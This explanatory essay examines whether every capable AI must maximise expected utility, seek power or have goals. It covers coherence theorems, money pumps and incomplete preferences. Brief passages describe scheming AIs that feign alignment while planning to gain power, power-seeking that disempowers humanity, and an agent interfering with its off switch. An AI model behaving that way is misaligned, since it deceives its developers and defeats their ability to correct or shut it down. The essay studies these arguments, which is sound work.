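# How strong is the evidence that every capable system must share some property?

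## What does it mean to say that every capable system must share a property?

Researchers who worry about advanced artificial intelligence often have to reason about systems that nobody has built yet. They cannot examine such systems, so several of their best-known arguments aim to show that any sufficiently capable system, whoever builds it and by whatever method, must have a certain property, or very probably will. The main claims are these:

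- A capable agent must have consistent preferences, because an agent with inconsistent ones will accept trades that leave it worse off.
- A system that can carry out long and difficult tasks must have goals of its own.
- Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stay in operation, gather resources and gain power.
- An agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of tasks must contain a world model, meaning information from which someone could predict the effects of its actions on its environment.
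- Minds that learn about the same world will arrive at the same concepts.
- Neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, represent the world more and more alike as they improve, and separately trained networks learn many of the same features and algorithms.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that a leading argument that AI may disempower humanity rests on a strong version of the claim about power, and that the main defences of the claim do not establish that version. The claim about shared concepts, if true, would be better news, because people could expect to find concepts they recognise inside a machine they do not understand.

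### Every, almost every, most

The wording of these claims varies widely, sometimes within a single page. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) wrote that certain drives would appear in "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design", then added in the next sentence "unless explicitly counteracted". A few lines later he expected "almost all systems" to resist changes to their standards for judging outcomes, though he mentioned some exceptional systems that would want to change theirs. Systems of any design, systems whose designers did not counteract the drives, and almost all systems are different sets, and an argument about one may fail for another.

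The strictest kind of claim is a necessity claim, which means that no system can be capable, in some stated sense, without having the property. One counterexample refutes it. A convergence claim is the weaker claim that systems tend towards the property as they become more capable. It allows exceptions, so a critic has to show that the tendency is missing or fades.

A claim about "most possible systems" also depends on how we count systems that may never exist. Training produces only a tiny, unrepresentative share of possible systems. Almost every real number is irrational, yet every price on a shop receipt is rational, because shops do not pick prices at random from the real numbers. Similarly, a property could belong to most possible systems but to none that anyone builds, or to every system anyone builds but not to most possible ones.

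Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, an entry on a site of explanatory articles about AI alignment, uses rough arithmetic to show how demanding a claim about every mind is. If designing a mind involves at least a billion yes-or-no choices, there are at least 2^1,000,000,000 possible designs. A claim about every design then has that many chances to be false, just as a claim that at least one design has a property has that many chances to be true. The size of this number is a reason to be wary of universal claims, but it doesn't disprove them. For example, mathematicians have proved that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, and that limit applies to all the designs, however many there are. The entry allows that most designs may share some properties, and suggests that if one of these is unwelcome, designers may be able to find an unusual design without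 it.

Showing that something is useful to capable systems also does not show that they will pursue it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement of instrumental convergence in 2012: some means, such as survival and resources, are useful for almost any final goal and so will be widely pursued. Thorstad separates the claim about usefulness from the claim about pursuit. Money would help with many of his goals, he says, but that does not mean he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He then identifies a still stronger claim that the argument for catastrophe needs, and that requires its own support: that many agents would pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity.

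Even the weakest version may be true but not much help in forecasting. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But he points out that we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they bring unless we know something about its final goals. He thinks the claim is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

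### Agents, preferences and networks

In this literature, an agent is something that receives observations and chooses actions. Agency comes in degrees. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, gives the examples of a thermostat that pursues a temperature, a chess program that plans many moves ahead, and a person who revises her goals and pursues them for years. An agent's policy is its rule, possibly random, for choosing the next action given everything it has seen and done so far.

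A preference ranks one option against another. A utility function represents those preferences as numbers, with higher numbers for what the agent prefers. When the outcome of an option is uncertain, its expected utility is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If an agent's utilities are 10 for a win, 6 for a draw and 0 for a loss, an even gamble between winning and losing has an expected utility of 5, so an agent that maximises expected utility takes the certain draw. An agent counts as an "expected utility maximiser" if an observer can describe its choices as picking the option with the highest expected utility, whether or not any such numbers exist inside it.

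Reward is a score that a training process assigns to an agent's actions, and reinforcement learning adjusts the agent's policy to earn more of it. The agent may end up pursuing something other than what earned the reward. Levine recounts the standard example, in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to move right rather than to seek the coin, which became clear when the coin was somewhere else.

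A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The largest networks have trillions of them. Training measures the network's error on a set of examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. A language model is a network trained to predict the next word or word fragment in a text, usually with further training to follow instructions. Very many settings of the weights fit the same examples but give different outputs on other inputs. Training arrives at only one of these settings, so claims about trained systems need their own evidence.

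A network processes an input, such as a photograph, by computing long lists of numbers. The pattern that stands for the photograph is the network's representation of it. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, formally define a representation as a function that assigns such a list to each input. Two networks can have similar representations even if their numbers differ. Researchers can test for this similarity by checking whether both networks place the same photographs close together.

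### Four kinds of support

A theorem establishes its conclusion for every system that meets its assumptions, including systems nobody has thought of. The conclusion may also be true of other systems, but the theorem does not establish that. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about "any agent", regardless of its architecture and training, provided it satisfies a regret bound. A regret bound limits how far an agent's performance may fall short of the best possible. If the best policy would reach a goal 80 per cent of the time and the permitted shortfall is a tenth of that, the agent has to succeed at least 72 per cent of the time. The same proportional limit applies to a large set of other goals.

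The result for "any agent" rests on assumptions that exclude some agents. The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that the agent can observe the state completely and get from any state to any other. A robot in a busy street doesn't meet these assumptions, because it sees only part of what matters and can cause permanent damage. The paper also proves that if an agent is skilled only at goals it must reach in the very next step, its policy reveals nothing useful about how the environment works.

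Real systems rarely meet a theorem's assumptions exactly, so someone has to show that the conclusion still holds when the assumptions are only nearly met. One way is to experiment. Richens and colleagues report recovering accurate world models from agents that strongly violated their theorem's assumption of competence. Another way is to prove a theorem from weaker assumptions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) covers agents that act partly at random, see only part of their environment and perform well only on average. Nayebi also warns against a common misreading of classical results, which show that an optimal controller *can* work from an internal estimate of its environment's state, but not that every optimal controller *must*.

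A selection argument starts from a pressure, such as training, competition or a designer's choices, and concludes that it will remove systems that lack the property. For example, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap until it has its original item back and less money. This series of trades is called a money pump, and Levine suggests that over time competition may favour agents that behave as if they were maximising something. The argument is good where the pressure exists, affects the property and leaves systems no easier way to avoid it. An agent loses nothing from circular preferences about things that nobody trades, and another agent might escape the pump by declining to trade. Nayebi makes the more general point that no theorem on internal structure can show that an agent must track distinctions its tasks never test.

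The premise of a counting argument is that most possible systems have the property, and the conclusion is that the ones we get will probably have it. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith has set out an argument of this kind for expecting schemers, AIs that pretend to share their developers' aims while planning to gain power. In his argument, schemers could have many different ulterior goals and non-schemers could not, so there seem to be more possible schemers. AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* attacks that inference.

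The share of a collection that has some property can depend on how its members are counted, and nothing about the collection determines how to count them. Among square tiles with sides of up to two metres, half have sides under one metre if every side length is equally likely, but only a quarter do if every area is equally likely. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, concede that what the best policies "tend" to do seems to depend on one's prior beliefs about the reward function, though they maintain that one can still meaningfully say an action is optimal for more reward functions than another. A defender of counting can fairly reply that the choice hardly matters where someone has checked that every reasonable way of counting gives the same answer. Even then, the count gives only a starting estimate, which we should revise using what we know about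 how developers train the system.

Of the four kinds of support, only an observed trend is sure to concern machines that exist. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did better on a range of tasks represented images more alike. A trend like this can support a convergence claim about models of the kind sampled, but it cannot establish a necessity claim, and by itself it does not show why the models are alike. Huh and colleagues observe that AI systems are also becoming more similar in architecture, so part of the likeness might come from shared engineering rather than from the world the models describe.

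Many of the arguments combine two or more of these. Turner and colleagues proved a theorem about a count, but someone can accept the proof and still doubt that the count has anything to do with trained systems. Levine gives an example where theorem and observation fit together better. Researchers examined networks trained on the multiplication tables of finite groups (abstract number-like systems) and found that they used a particular algorithm. A theorem shows that this algorithm gives the right answers.

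### Ways to assume the conclusion

An argument is circular if it relies on a premise or definition that nobody would accept unless they already believed the conclusion. It isn't enough that the premises imply the conclusion, since that is true of every valid proof. Circularity can enter an argument in at least four ways.

A claim about every capable system can be true because of how "capable" is defined. Every capable sailor can swim, for example, if we don't count anyone who can't swim as a capable sailor. Some definition is unavoidable, and a demanding one is fine if it is kept explicit. Turner and colleagues use optimal policies to represent highly intelligent agents, and state that extending their results to learned policies is future work. The argument becomes circular when someone proves a result for a special sense of "capable" and then claims it for the ordinary sense.

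A property can also be so weak that everything has it. If a utility function can range over complete histories of the world, any behaviour counts as optimal under the function that assigns 1 to the history that actually occurred and 0 to all others. Even a stone then maximises utility, so the claim that every capable agent does so is true but doesn't help predict what an agent or a stone will do.

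A claim about what most capable systems share also depends on how the possibilities are counted. If a list of possible manners has one entry for politeness and forty for kinds of rudeness, counting each entry equally implies that most guests at a party will be rude. Splitting politeness into eighty kinds would reverse that conclusion, even though the guests are the same.

Finally, an argument that systems must agree may assume that they already do. For example, any two critics will rank films alike if they have the same taste in films. This fault is harder to judge than the others, because an argument may legitimately assume one sort of agreement and derive another. *Natural Latents* (2025), by Wentworth and Lorell, gives conditions under which one agent is guaranteed to be able to express its latents in terms of another agent's. A latent is a variable, such as the bias of a coin, that a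 model does not observe but uses to explain what it observes. According to Levine, the two agents' models must already make the same predictions. Agents that make the same predictions might still use different concepts, so a proof that rules this out is informative. But it gives no reason to expect two agents to make the same predictions in the first place.

### Four questions for any such claim

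Four questions bring most of these problems into the open:

1. What exactly is the property?
2. Over which systems does the claim range?
3. Which premise does the work?
4. What would a counterexample look like?

One example is the claim that every strong chess program looks ahead. The property might be that the program examines positions that could arise later in the game. The claim might cover every possible program that beats human masters, or only those written so far. It depends on the premise that no other way of choosing moves is good enough, which a defender would have to prove or support with evidence. A program that beats masters by judging only the current position would be a counterexample.

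Suppose someone claims that every strong chess program must look ahead, and is then shown one that doesn't appear to. They may reply that it looks ahead in some hidden way, and they may be right. But they need a test for hidden look-ahead that a strong program could fail. If no result would count as failing, they are deciding how to use the words "look ahead" rather than making a claim about chess programs.

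## Do the coherence theorems prove that capable agents maximise expected utility?

The claim that capable agents must have consistent preferences usually appeals to mathematics. Researchers cite a family of "coherence theorems" and argue as follows:

1. An agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, meaning a course of action that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.
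2. Sufficiently capable agents do not follow dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently capable agents maximise expected utility.

Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in a 2007 paper on self-improving AI. He set out to derive the central theorem of expected utility theory "from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms". By a vulnerability he meant a pattern of preferences that makes an agent lose resources for no benefit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI alignment research, developed the argument in essays from 2015 and 2019. He was impressed that so many separate theorems seemed to point to expected utility, and that no rival theory had comparable support. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, reconstructs the argument to criticise it, and notes that Yudkowsky's own views are more nuanced than the bare steps suggest.

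The argument shaped much research. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), many researchers assumed that every advanced AI system would maximise expected utility, so they came to treat AI alignment as the problem of aligning an expected utility maximiser.

### What the theorems establish

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley went through the theorems that people cite and found that none of them states step 1.

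The most famous is the theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences over lotteries, where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. An observer can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries X and Y, the agent prefers X, prefers Y or is indifferent between them.
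- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, then it also prefers a probability p of X (and otherwise Z) to the same probability p of Y (and otherwise Z). This holds for every Z and for every p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some gamble between X and Z to having Y for certain, and prefers Y for certain to some other gamble between X and Z.

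The theorem shows that an agent satisfies the axioms if and only if it maximises expected utility, so an agent that breaks even one axiom is not an expected utility maximiser. Nothing in the theorem concerns trades or losses.

Leonard Savage's theorem is of the same kind. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, whereas Savage derived them from the agent's preferences. Dominated strategies don't appear in his theorem either.

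Dutch book arguments do involve a guaranteed loss. Suppose an agent thinks that rain has a 60 per cent chance and that no rain also has a 60 per cent chance. It will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and 60p for another worth £1 if it doesn't. It spends £1.20 on the two tickets and collects £1 whatever the weather. These arguments show that an agent's degrees of belief must obey the rules of probability if it is to avoid such bets. But an agent's beliefs about the weather could obey those rules even if it had no consistent preferences about anything else.

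The complete class theorem comes closest to step 1. It is about policies for choosing an action based on what one observes. A policy is undominated if no other policy does better in some circumstances and worse in none. The theorem states that a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility under some assignment of probabilities that gives every circumstance a positive chance. However, the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences over the results of its actions are complete and transitive.

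| Result | What it constrains | Mentions domination or sure loss? | Completeness of preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences over lotteries | No | One of the axioms |
| Savage | Preferences, and beliefs derived from them | No | One of the axioms |
| Dutch books | Degrees of belief | Yes | Not addressed |
| Complete class theorem | Policies | Yes | Assumed from the start |

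Anyone who uses the complete class theorem to show that capable agents must have complete preferences is therefore arguing in a circle. According to Thornley, Omohundro also overlooked completeness in his paper, and so mistook preferences that merely contain no cycles for a full ranking of the options.

Some readers thought this criticism unfair. One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* preferred Yudkowsky's looser definition, under which a coherence theorem is any result showing that agents that avoid some kind of self-defeating behaviour have some kind of consistency. Many such theorems exist. Thornley replied that people may use the term as they like, but that no choice of behaviour and consistency gives a true theorem that can also serve as step 1.

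Both sides have a point. A plain-English summary of a theorem needn't list every assumption, but readers of this argument need to know that it assumes completeness, because an agent with incomplete preferences is a counterexample to the conclusion.

### Indifference and preferential gaps

Completeness requires that an agent offered X and Y either prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports that economists have often defended this axiom on the grounds that the agent has to do something, but lists Savage himself among several theorists who argued that rationality does not require it.

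The defence overlooks the difference between indifference and what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Someone who is indifferent between two options will prefer either one if it is improved even slightly. For example, if she doesn't mind which of two pots she gets, each holding ten dollar bills, one more bill in either pot settles the matter. When she has a preferential gap, some small improvements don't settle the choice. She may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and an extra dollar with the egg probably won't give her one. Preferences that contain such gaps are incomplete.

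If she has to choose between the egg and the album, she will choose somehow, but her choice won't show that she ranks one above the other. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) apply this to training language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. A person who has to pick between answers she can't compare may pick differently the next time. They prove that if she does, she will look irrational to a system that learns from her choices.

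Incomplete preferences also have a mathematical theory. *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) describes work that represents them by a set of expected utilities instead of a single one. The set is like a committee whose members each have a full ranking of the options. The committee prefers one option to another only when its members agree, and leaves the two unranked when they disagree.

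### The money pump and Thornley's way out

A money-pump argument might establish completeness even if no theorem does. Suppose an agent prefers the egg with an extra dollar (A) to the egg alone (A−), but has a gap between A and the album (B) and another between B and A−.

The agent starts with A. A trader offers to swap it for B, and the agent may accept because it doesn't prefer A to B. The trader then offers to swap B for A−, and the agent may accept again because it doesn't prefer B to A−. It now has A−, although it could have kept A by refusing to trade. If it knew in advance that both offers were coming, it has followed a dominated strategy.

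An agent with circular preferences wants each trade that ruins it, whereas this agent has no preference for or against either trade, so it could equally well decline. Thornley proposes that it follow a policy of never choosing an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. If the agent swaps A for B, it has turned down A. Since A− is worse than A, the agent then refuses to swap B for A−. Keeping B doesn't go against any of its preferences.

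Thornley argues that the policy could never force an agent to act against its preferences in any other series of choices, assuming that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones.

Take an agent that can have A now, or move on and choose between B and C. It will move on only if at least one of B and C is no worse than A. Suppose it moves on and the policy then rules out B because B is worse than A. The policy would make the agent act against its preferences only if C were worse than B. But then C would also be worse than A, by transitivity, and the agent would not have moved on.

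The policy relies on the agent having transitive preferences and foreseeing its later options. If the agent prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C, the policy can rule out B and leave it with C, which it likes less. An agent that can't foresee its later options might turn down A and then find that everything left is worse, so that the policy rules out every option. Thornley thinks this ignorance doesn't count against the agent's preferences, since an agent with complete preferences can also regret a choice it made in ignorance.

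### Gustafsson's defence of the axioms

Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) makes the fullest case on the other side. It uses money-pump arguments to defend every axiom of expected utility theory and answers the standard objections to them.

One of these objections is that an agent that foresees the trap will decline the first trade. This is a weak defence of circular preferences. An earlier money pump works even on agents that look ahead by backward induction. A critic could object that backward induction assumes the agent would keep trusting its own rationality even at points it could reach only by acting irrationally. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) presents a pump that avoids this objection. The case against circular preferences is therefore fairly strong, at least for agents that somebody might trade with.

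The case for completeness is weaker, and the rest of the book depends on it, since Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete. His argument for completeness needs a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability, under which whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen, not on what the agent has passed up. So when the trader offers A− for B, it doesn't matter that the agent once had A, and accepting is as rational as refusing. Thornley's policy violates the principle because it requires the agent to refuse A− on the grounds that it once had A.

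The blog post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that the principle assumes agents have no memory. That is slightly overstated, since an agent could remember everything and still give the past no weight. The principle also has some appeal. Someone who inherited the album and someone who swapped an egg for it have the same options from now on, and it is odd that only one of them should have to refuse A−.

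But Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, while the argument about AI depends on what machines will do. A computer program can easily keep a list of rejected options, and doing so prevents the loss. A developer who wanted to protect an agent with gaps in its preferences would have little reason to leave the list out just because a philosophical principle forbids it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the success of such policies counts against Decision-Tree Separability even as a principle of rationality. They add that many decision theorists require only that the preferences an agent does have all fit some complete and consistent ranking.

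A separate problem, which Bales points out, is that Gustafsson's argument for the continuity axiom does not end in a guaranteed loss. Consider an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but won't accept any risk of C, however small, for the sake of getting A. It will pay a penny to remove a 10 per cent risk of C, and a penny to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. That is strange, but the agent gets something it wants each time. Bales imagines an AI that treats infinite suffering as infinitely bad. It would behave this way, but he doubts that a swindler could easily exploit it, because it would consider whether it had a better use for the money.

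### A formal rule for agents with gaps

Thornley's policy is a sketch with a short proof. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) turns the idea into a formal theory that also covers uncertainty.

Petersen starts from Strong Maximality, a rule from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). The agent first discards every option that is worse than some other option. It then discards anything it regards as exactly equal to a discarded option, and may take any of the rest. Petersen applies this rule to whole plans and adds a tie-breaker: among the plans that are acceptable now, the agent picks one that was not worse than another of them earlier. He calls the result Dynamic Strong Maximality.

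He separates two ways of losing. An agent is exploitable if its preferences can compel it to take a sure loss. It fails to be "opportunistic" if its preferences allow it to take a sure loss or miss a sure gain. The pump with the egg and the album is a danger of the second kind. An agent can avoid being forced into a loss, even without foresight, as long as its preferences contain no circles, meaning that no chain of options, each at least as good as the next, ends in one that the agent strictly prefers to the first.

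Avoiding the other kind of loss takes planning. Petersen shows that his rule is enough both for agents that make a fresh plan at every step and for agents that reason backwards from the end. When the future is uncertain, the proof for agents that replan assumes that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent intends to do afterwards. The proof for agents that reason backwards doesn't make this assumption. Bradley's original rule, which lacks the tie-breaker, isn't enough for agents that reason backwards.

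Agents with incomplete preferences can therefore avoid dominated strategies. These agents do not maximise expected utility, so step 1 is not true of every agent.

### Do the gaps close anyway?

A defender of the argument can fall back on the claim that an agent with gaps in its preferences may be able to avoid losses only by acting as if it had no gaps. John Wentworth and David Lorell made a similar argument in their 2023 essay "Why Not Subagents?". They treated an agent with gaps as a group of subagents that changes course only when every member approves. They argued that such a group does better by filling its gaps, because the members can gain by trading with one another, each giving way where it cares less.

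A small example shows the sort of gain they had in mind. Suppose an agent chooses between A and B on Monday and between A− and B on Tuesday, and cares only about which two items it ends up with. Each choice on its own falls in a gap, so the agent might take B on Monday and A− on Tuesday. But taking A on Monday and B on Tuesday would leave it with A and B, which is better than B and A−, so an agent that plans ahead will rule out the worse plan.

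Each of the three remaining plans fits a complete ranking. An agent that ranks the album below both versions of the egg would take A and then A−. One that ranks the album between them would take A and then B, and one that ranks it above both would take B twice. No ranking fits the plan that the agent ruled out. So in this example, if an agent with gaps avoids a loss, it acts like some agent without gaps.

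Wentworth made a similar complaint about Petersen's rule in the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. As he understood it, the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan, so all the gaps in its preferences close at the first moment. Petersen replied that choosing a plan doesn't reveal a preference for it. An agent that picks B when offered A and B could pick A if offered the same options again. His example was a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, we can tell where it will end up, but we couldn't have predicted its direction from its preferences.

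The two of them were partly talking about different things. The agent in the example acts as if its preferences were complete when it follows a single plan made with full foresight, but it may not do so across separate occasions. In the original money pump, an agent that follows Thornley's policy ends up with A or B and never with A−, exactly like an agent that is indifferent between A and B. But if both agents must choose between B and A− without having been offered A, the indifferent agent always takes B, while Thornley's agent may take A− because of the gap in its preferences. No single ranking of the three items describes what Thornley's agent does in both situations. An observer could restore a complete ranking by treating "A− after turning down A" as a separate item, but that much freedom would let him fit a ranking to any behaviour.

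Gaps in an agent's preferences are harder to maintain when it gets offers it did not foresee. Suppose the agent swaps A for B, expecting no further offers, and is then offered A−. To avoid ending up with A− when it could have kept A, it must keep B, although it has no preference between B and A−. Petersen concedes that new options can close gaps in this way, but proves that some freedom of choice remains if the options fall into separate classes, where the agent can compare any two options within a class but none across classes. In that case, at least one option from each class will always be one the agent may freely choose.

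That condition is demanding. Someone who can't choose between the egg and the album would probably choose the egg if it came with a million dollars. She can then compare the album with the egg and the money together, and that package with the egg alone, but not the album with the egg alone, so her options don't fall into separate classes. Petersen's limit applies only to gaps that would remain however much one option were improved, and many ordinary gaps are not like that.

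The question matters in practice because Thornley wants to use gaps in an agent's preferences to make AI safer. He hopes that an agent with no preference between being shut down sooner and later would have no reason to interfere with its off switch. Wentworth argued that this depends on what the agent does after it has settled on a plan, and that it might defend a plan in which nobody presses the switch. Petersen agreed that his own rule would not prevent this by itself, but said that Thornley's proposal adds requirements that would.

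Bales wants to model how AI systems behave and is not much concerned with the preferences behind that behaviour. He suspects, without arguing the point, that the money pump for completeness succeeds for this purpose. The Monday and Tuesday example gives his suspicion some support, but it also shows that little would follow if he were right, because three different rankings remain possible and the argument gives no reason to favour any of them.

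### Will developers build agents that nobody can exploit?

Even if a flawless money pump supported every axiom, we would know only that an agent that breaks an axiom could suffer a sure loss in some possible series of trades. Step 2 also requires that people will build or train capable agents so that the agents can't suffer such a loss. Bales treats this as a separate premise and rejects it.

This is a selection argument, and the pressures it relies on are real. Developers work hard to make their systems competent, keep the better ones and drop the others, and increasingly use AI to help. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, these pressures should reduce exploitability. Whether they eliminate it depends on how much it reduces competence and how hard it is to remove.

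Bales first looks at institutions already under heavy competitive pressure. Many company boards decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice ranks three options X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Z, X, Y, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. A majority then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, so the board has circular preferences although each member's preferences are consistent. Yet majority voting has survived intense competition. Presumably nobody manages to run the money pump, or the advantages of voting outweigh the risk. The comparison is loose, since boards vote partly to share power among their members, and most developers don't have that aim when designing the inside of a machine. But it shows that competition can leave an exploitable decision procedure in place for a very long time.

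To exploit an agent whose preferences violate the axioms, a trader usually has to know the pattern in those preferences, want to use it, and have the right goods to offer. Satisfying the axioms does not protect an agent from the usual ways of taking advantage of someone, such as fraud, threats and better information. Bales leaves open whether AI systems might exploit one another more easily than people do, for example by reading each other's code.

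Removing exploitability also takes resources. Effort that goes into making an agent's preferences coherent could instead go into making it better at judging markets or spotting lies. Maximising expected utility exactly is also intractable when an agent distinguishes finely between possible states of the world. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can feasibly compute choices that satisfy the axioms. Agents in these cases have to approximate. Bales accepts that a close approximation would preserve much of the argument, but points out that improving the approximation uses resources too.

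An AI with circular preferences also has at least one reason not to design a successor with consistent ones. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A consistent successor must lack one of these preferences. If it prefers A to C instead, it will sometimes pay to swap C for A, which its designer regards as paying to make things worse.

Bales acknowledges that nobody has measured the costs and benefits he is weighing, and someone who expects AI systems to trade constantly with clever and hostile opponents could reasonably weigh them differently. He accepts the convergence claim that pressure for competence will tend to push AI systems towards behaviour that nobody can exploit, most of all in situations they meet often or where exploitation is a serious danger. Researchers can measure whether real systems are moving in this direction. But even if a system became completely unexploitable,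 we could predict little about what it would do without also knowing something about what its utility function contains.

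## Must a system that can carry out long tasks have goals of its own?

Even if every capable agent maximised expected utility, it wouldn't follow that every capable agent has goals in the ordinary sense, because a utility function can reward anything, including the agent's own movements. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised this objection against people who inferred from the coherence theorems that advanced AI would be goal-directed. Grace (2021) reconstructs his argument in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* to answer it. She describes a goal-directed system as one that consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

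### Utility functions that fit anything

If a utility function can depend on complete histories, even a stone maximises one, and so does a robot that twitches its arm left or right three times. If the robot goes left, right, right, we can assign 1 to that history and 0 to the seven others. Someone who knows the robot's rule for every situation can write the function in advance by awarding a point each time the robot follows the rule. If the robot tosses a coin before each twitch, we can say that it is indifferent between all eight histories.

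The same trick can excuse the victim of a money pump. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and back ends up where she started, with less money. As Grace points out, the airline hasn't exploited her, because she wanted to spend some time in Paris. Likewise, an agent that pays for a series of swaps and ends up with what it had at the start might have wanted the swaps themselves.

A robot that only twitches can maximise expected utility and still be harmless. To conclude that a machine is dangerous because it maximises expected utility, we need a further premise about its goals. Shah's logic is sound, but it leaves open how easily someone could supply that premise.

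### Caring only about the end

In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), John Wentworth and David Lorell prove a coherence theorem for an agent whose utility depends only on the state of the world at a fixed final time. In their setting, the current state and the agent's action determine the next state, with no randomness.

Suppose a robot can move to any of three rooms, red, green or blue, once a minute for an hour, and only the room it ends in matters. This robot always stays where it is. When it starts in red, it ends in red although it could have gone to blue, which is optimal only if blue is worth no more than red. When it starts in blue, it ends in blue, which is optimal only if red is worth no more than blue. The same reasoning applies to green, so the robot's behaviour is optimal only if all three rooms are worth exactly the same, and in that case any behaviour would be optimal.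 By contrast, a robot that goes to blue from every starting room behaves optimally if blue is worth most.

The general proof works backwards from the final states. The value of an earlier state is the value of the best final state that the agent can still reach from it. Suppose that at a given time the agent picks state X over state Y from one starting state, and Y over X from another. If it is choosing optimally, X and Y must be equally valuable, and so must the final states they lead to. A chain of such equalities may include every final state, in which case the agent has no reason to prefer one over another. Wentworth and Lorell show that if some final states fall outside the chain, the policy is optimal for some set of unequal values.

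So coherence does rule out some behavior once we restrict what utility can depend on. The theorem doesn't require a trader or swindler to exploit the agent, and it extends to agents that only come close to the best result. For those agents, inconsistent choices imply that the values differ by no more than a small margin. However, we can't apply the theorem after watching a single run. A robot that sits in the red room for an hour may like red, and we would have to know what it does from the other rooms to find the inconsistency.

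Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the proof depends on giving no reward before the end. If we can choose a reward for each step, we can reward whatever the agent does heavily enough to outweigh the final value, so any policy can again be made optimal. The proof also fails for an agent that is unsure what state it is in.

The robot that stays put might be saving electricity or obeying an instruction not to move. It would then care about what happens along the way, and its behaviour would not be incoherent under the theorem. The theorem describes how agents behave if they care only about a distant result, which is already very close to having a goal. One commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* asked why we should expect a superintelligence to come from this restricted set. The best answer is probably that developers often reward agents for results. If an agent is rewarded only when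 its finished program passes a set of tests, training will favour behaviour that helps it pass. But this incentive depends on the training method, and developers who also score the steps along the way create a different one.

### A pressure towards goals

Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent in principle, but she thinks coherence arguments matter if they change how likely different behaviours are. These arguments may describe a pressure towards consistent preferences that works in several ways. An agent might resolve conflicts among its own preferences, its makers might resolve them, or the agent might lose out to more consistent competitors.

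Her argument depends on what happens inside the agent. She imagines an assistant program that offers to buy a gym membership at $5 a week, agrees to pay $7 for a version with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It ends up paying $6 for no more than the $5 membership provided. We could say that it wanted exactly this sequence of deals. But if it actually contains separate preferences for saving money and for better memberships, and weighs them differently from one comparison to the next, then it is wasting money by its own standards, and both the program and its user have a reason to change how it chooses.

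Grace expects such repairs to make agents more goal-directed. An agent with no fixed view on whether a red ball is worth ten blue balls or fifteen will probably settle on a figure such as twelve. It is much less likely to come to prefer the exact series of trades it happened to make. With a fixed exchange rate, it wastes less and so gets more of what it already wanted.

Bales's point about exploitability applies here too, because the pressure will change an agent only if it loses more through the waste than it would through the repair. The gym mistake costs $52 a year, which justifies a $20 repair but not a $500 one, unless the program makes the same mistake for many customers. Grace says nobody knows how strong the pressure is. People still choose inconsistently between certain gambles after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, though she adds that computers have sometimes quickly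 done what took that long to evolve.

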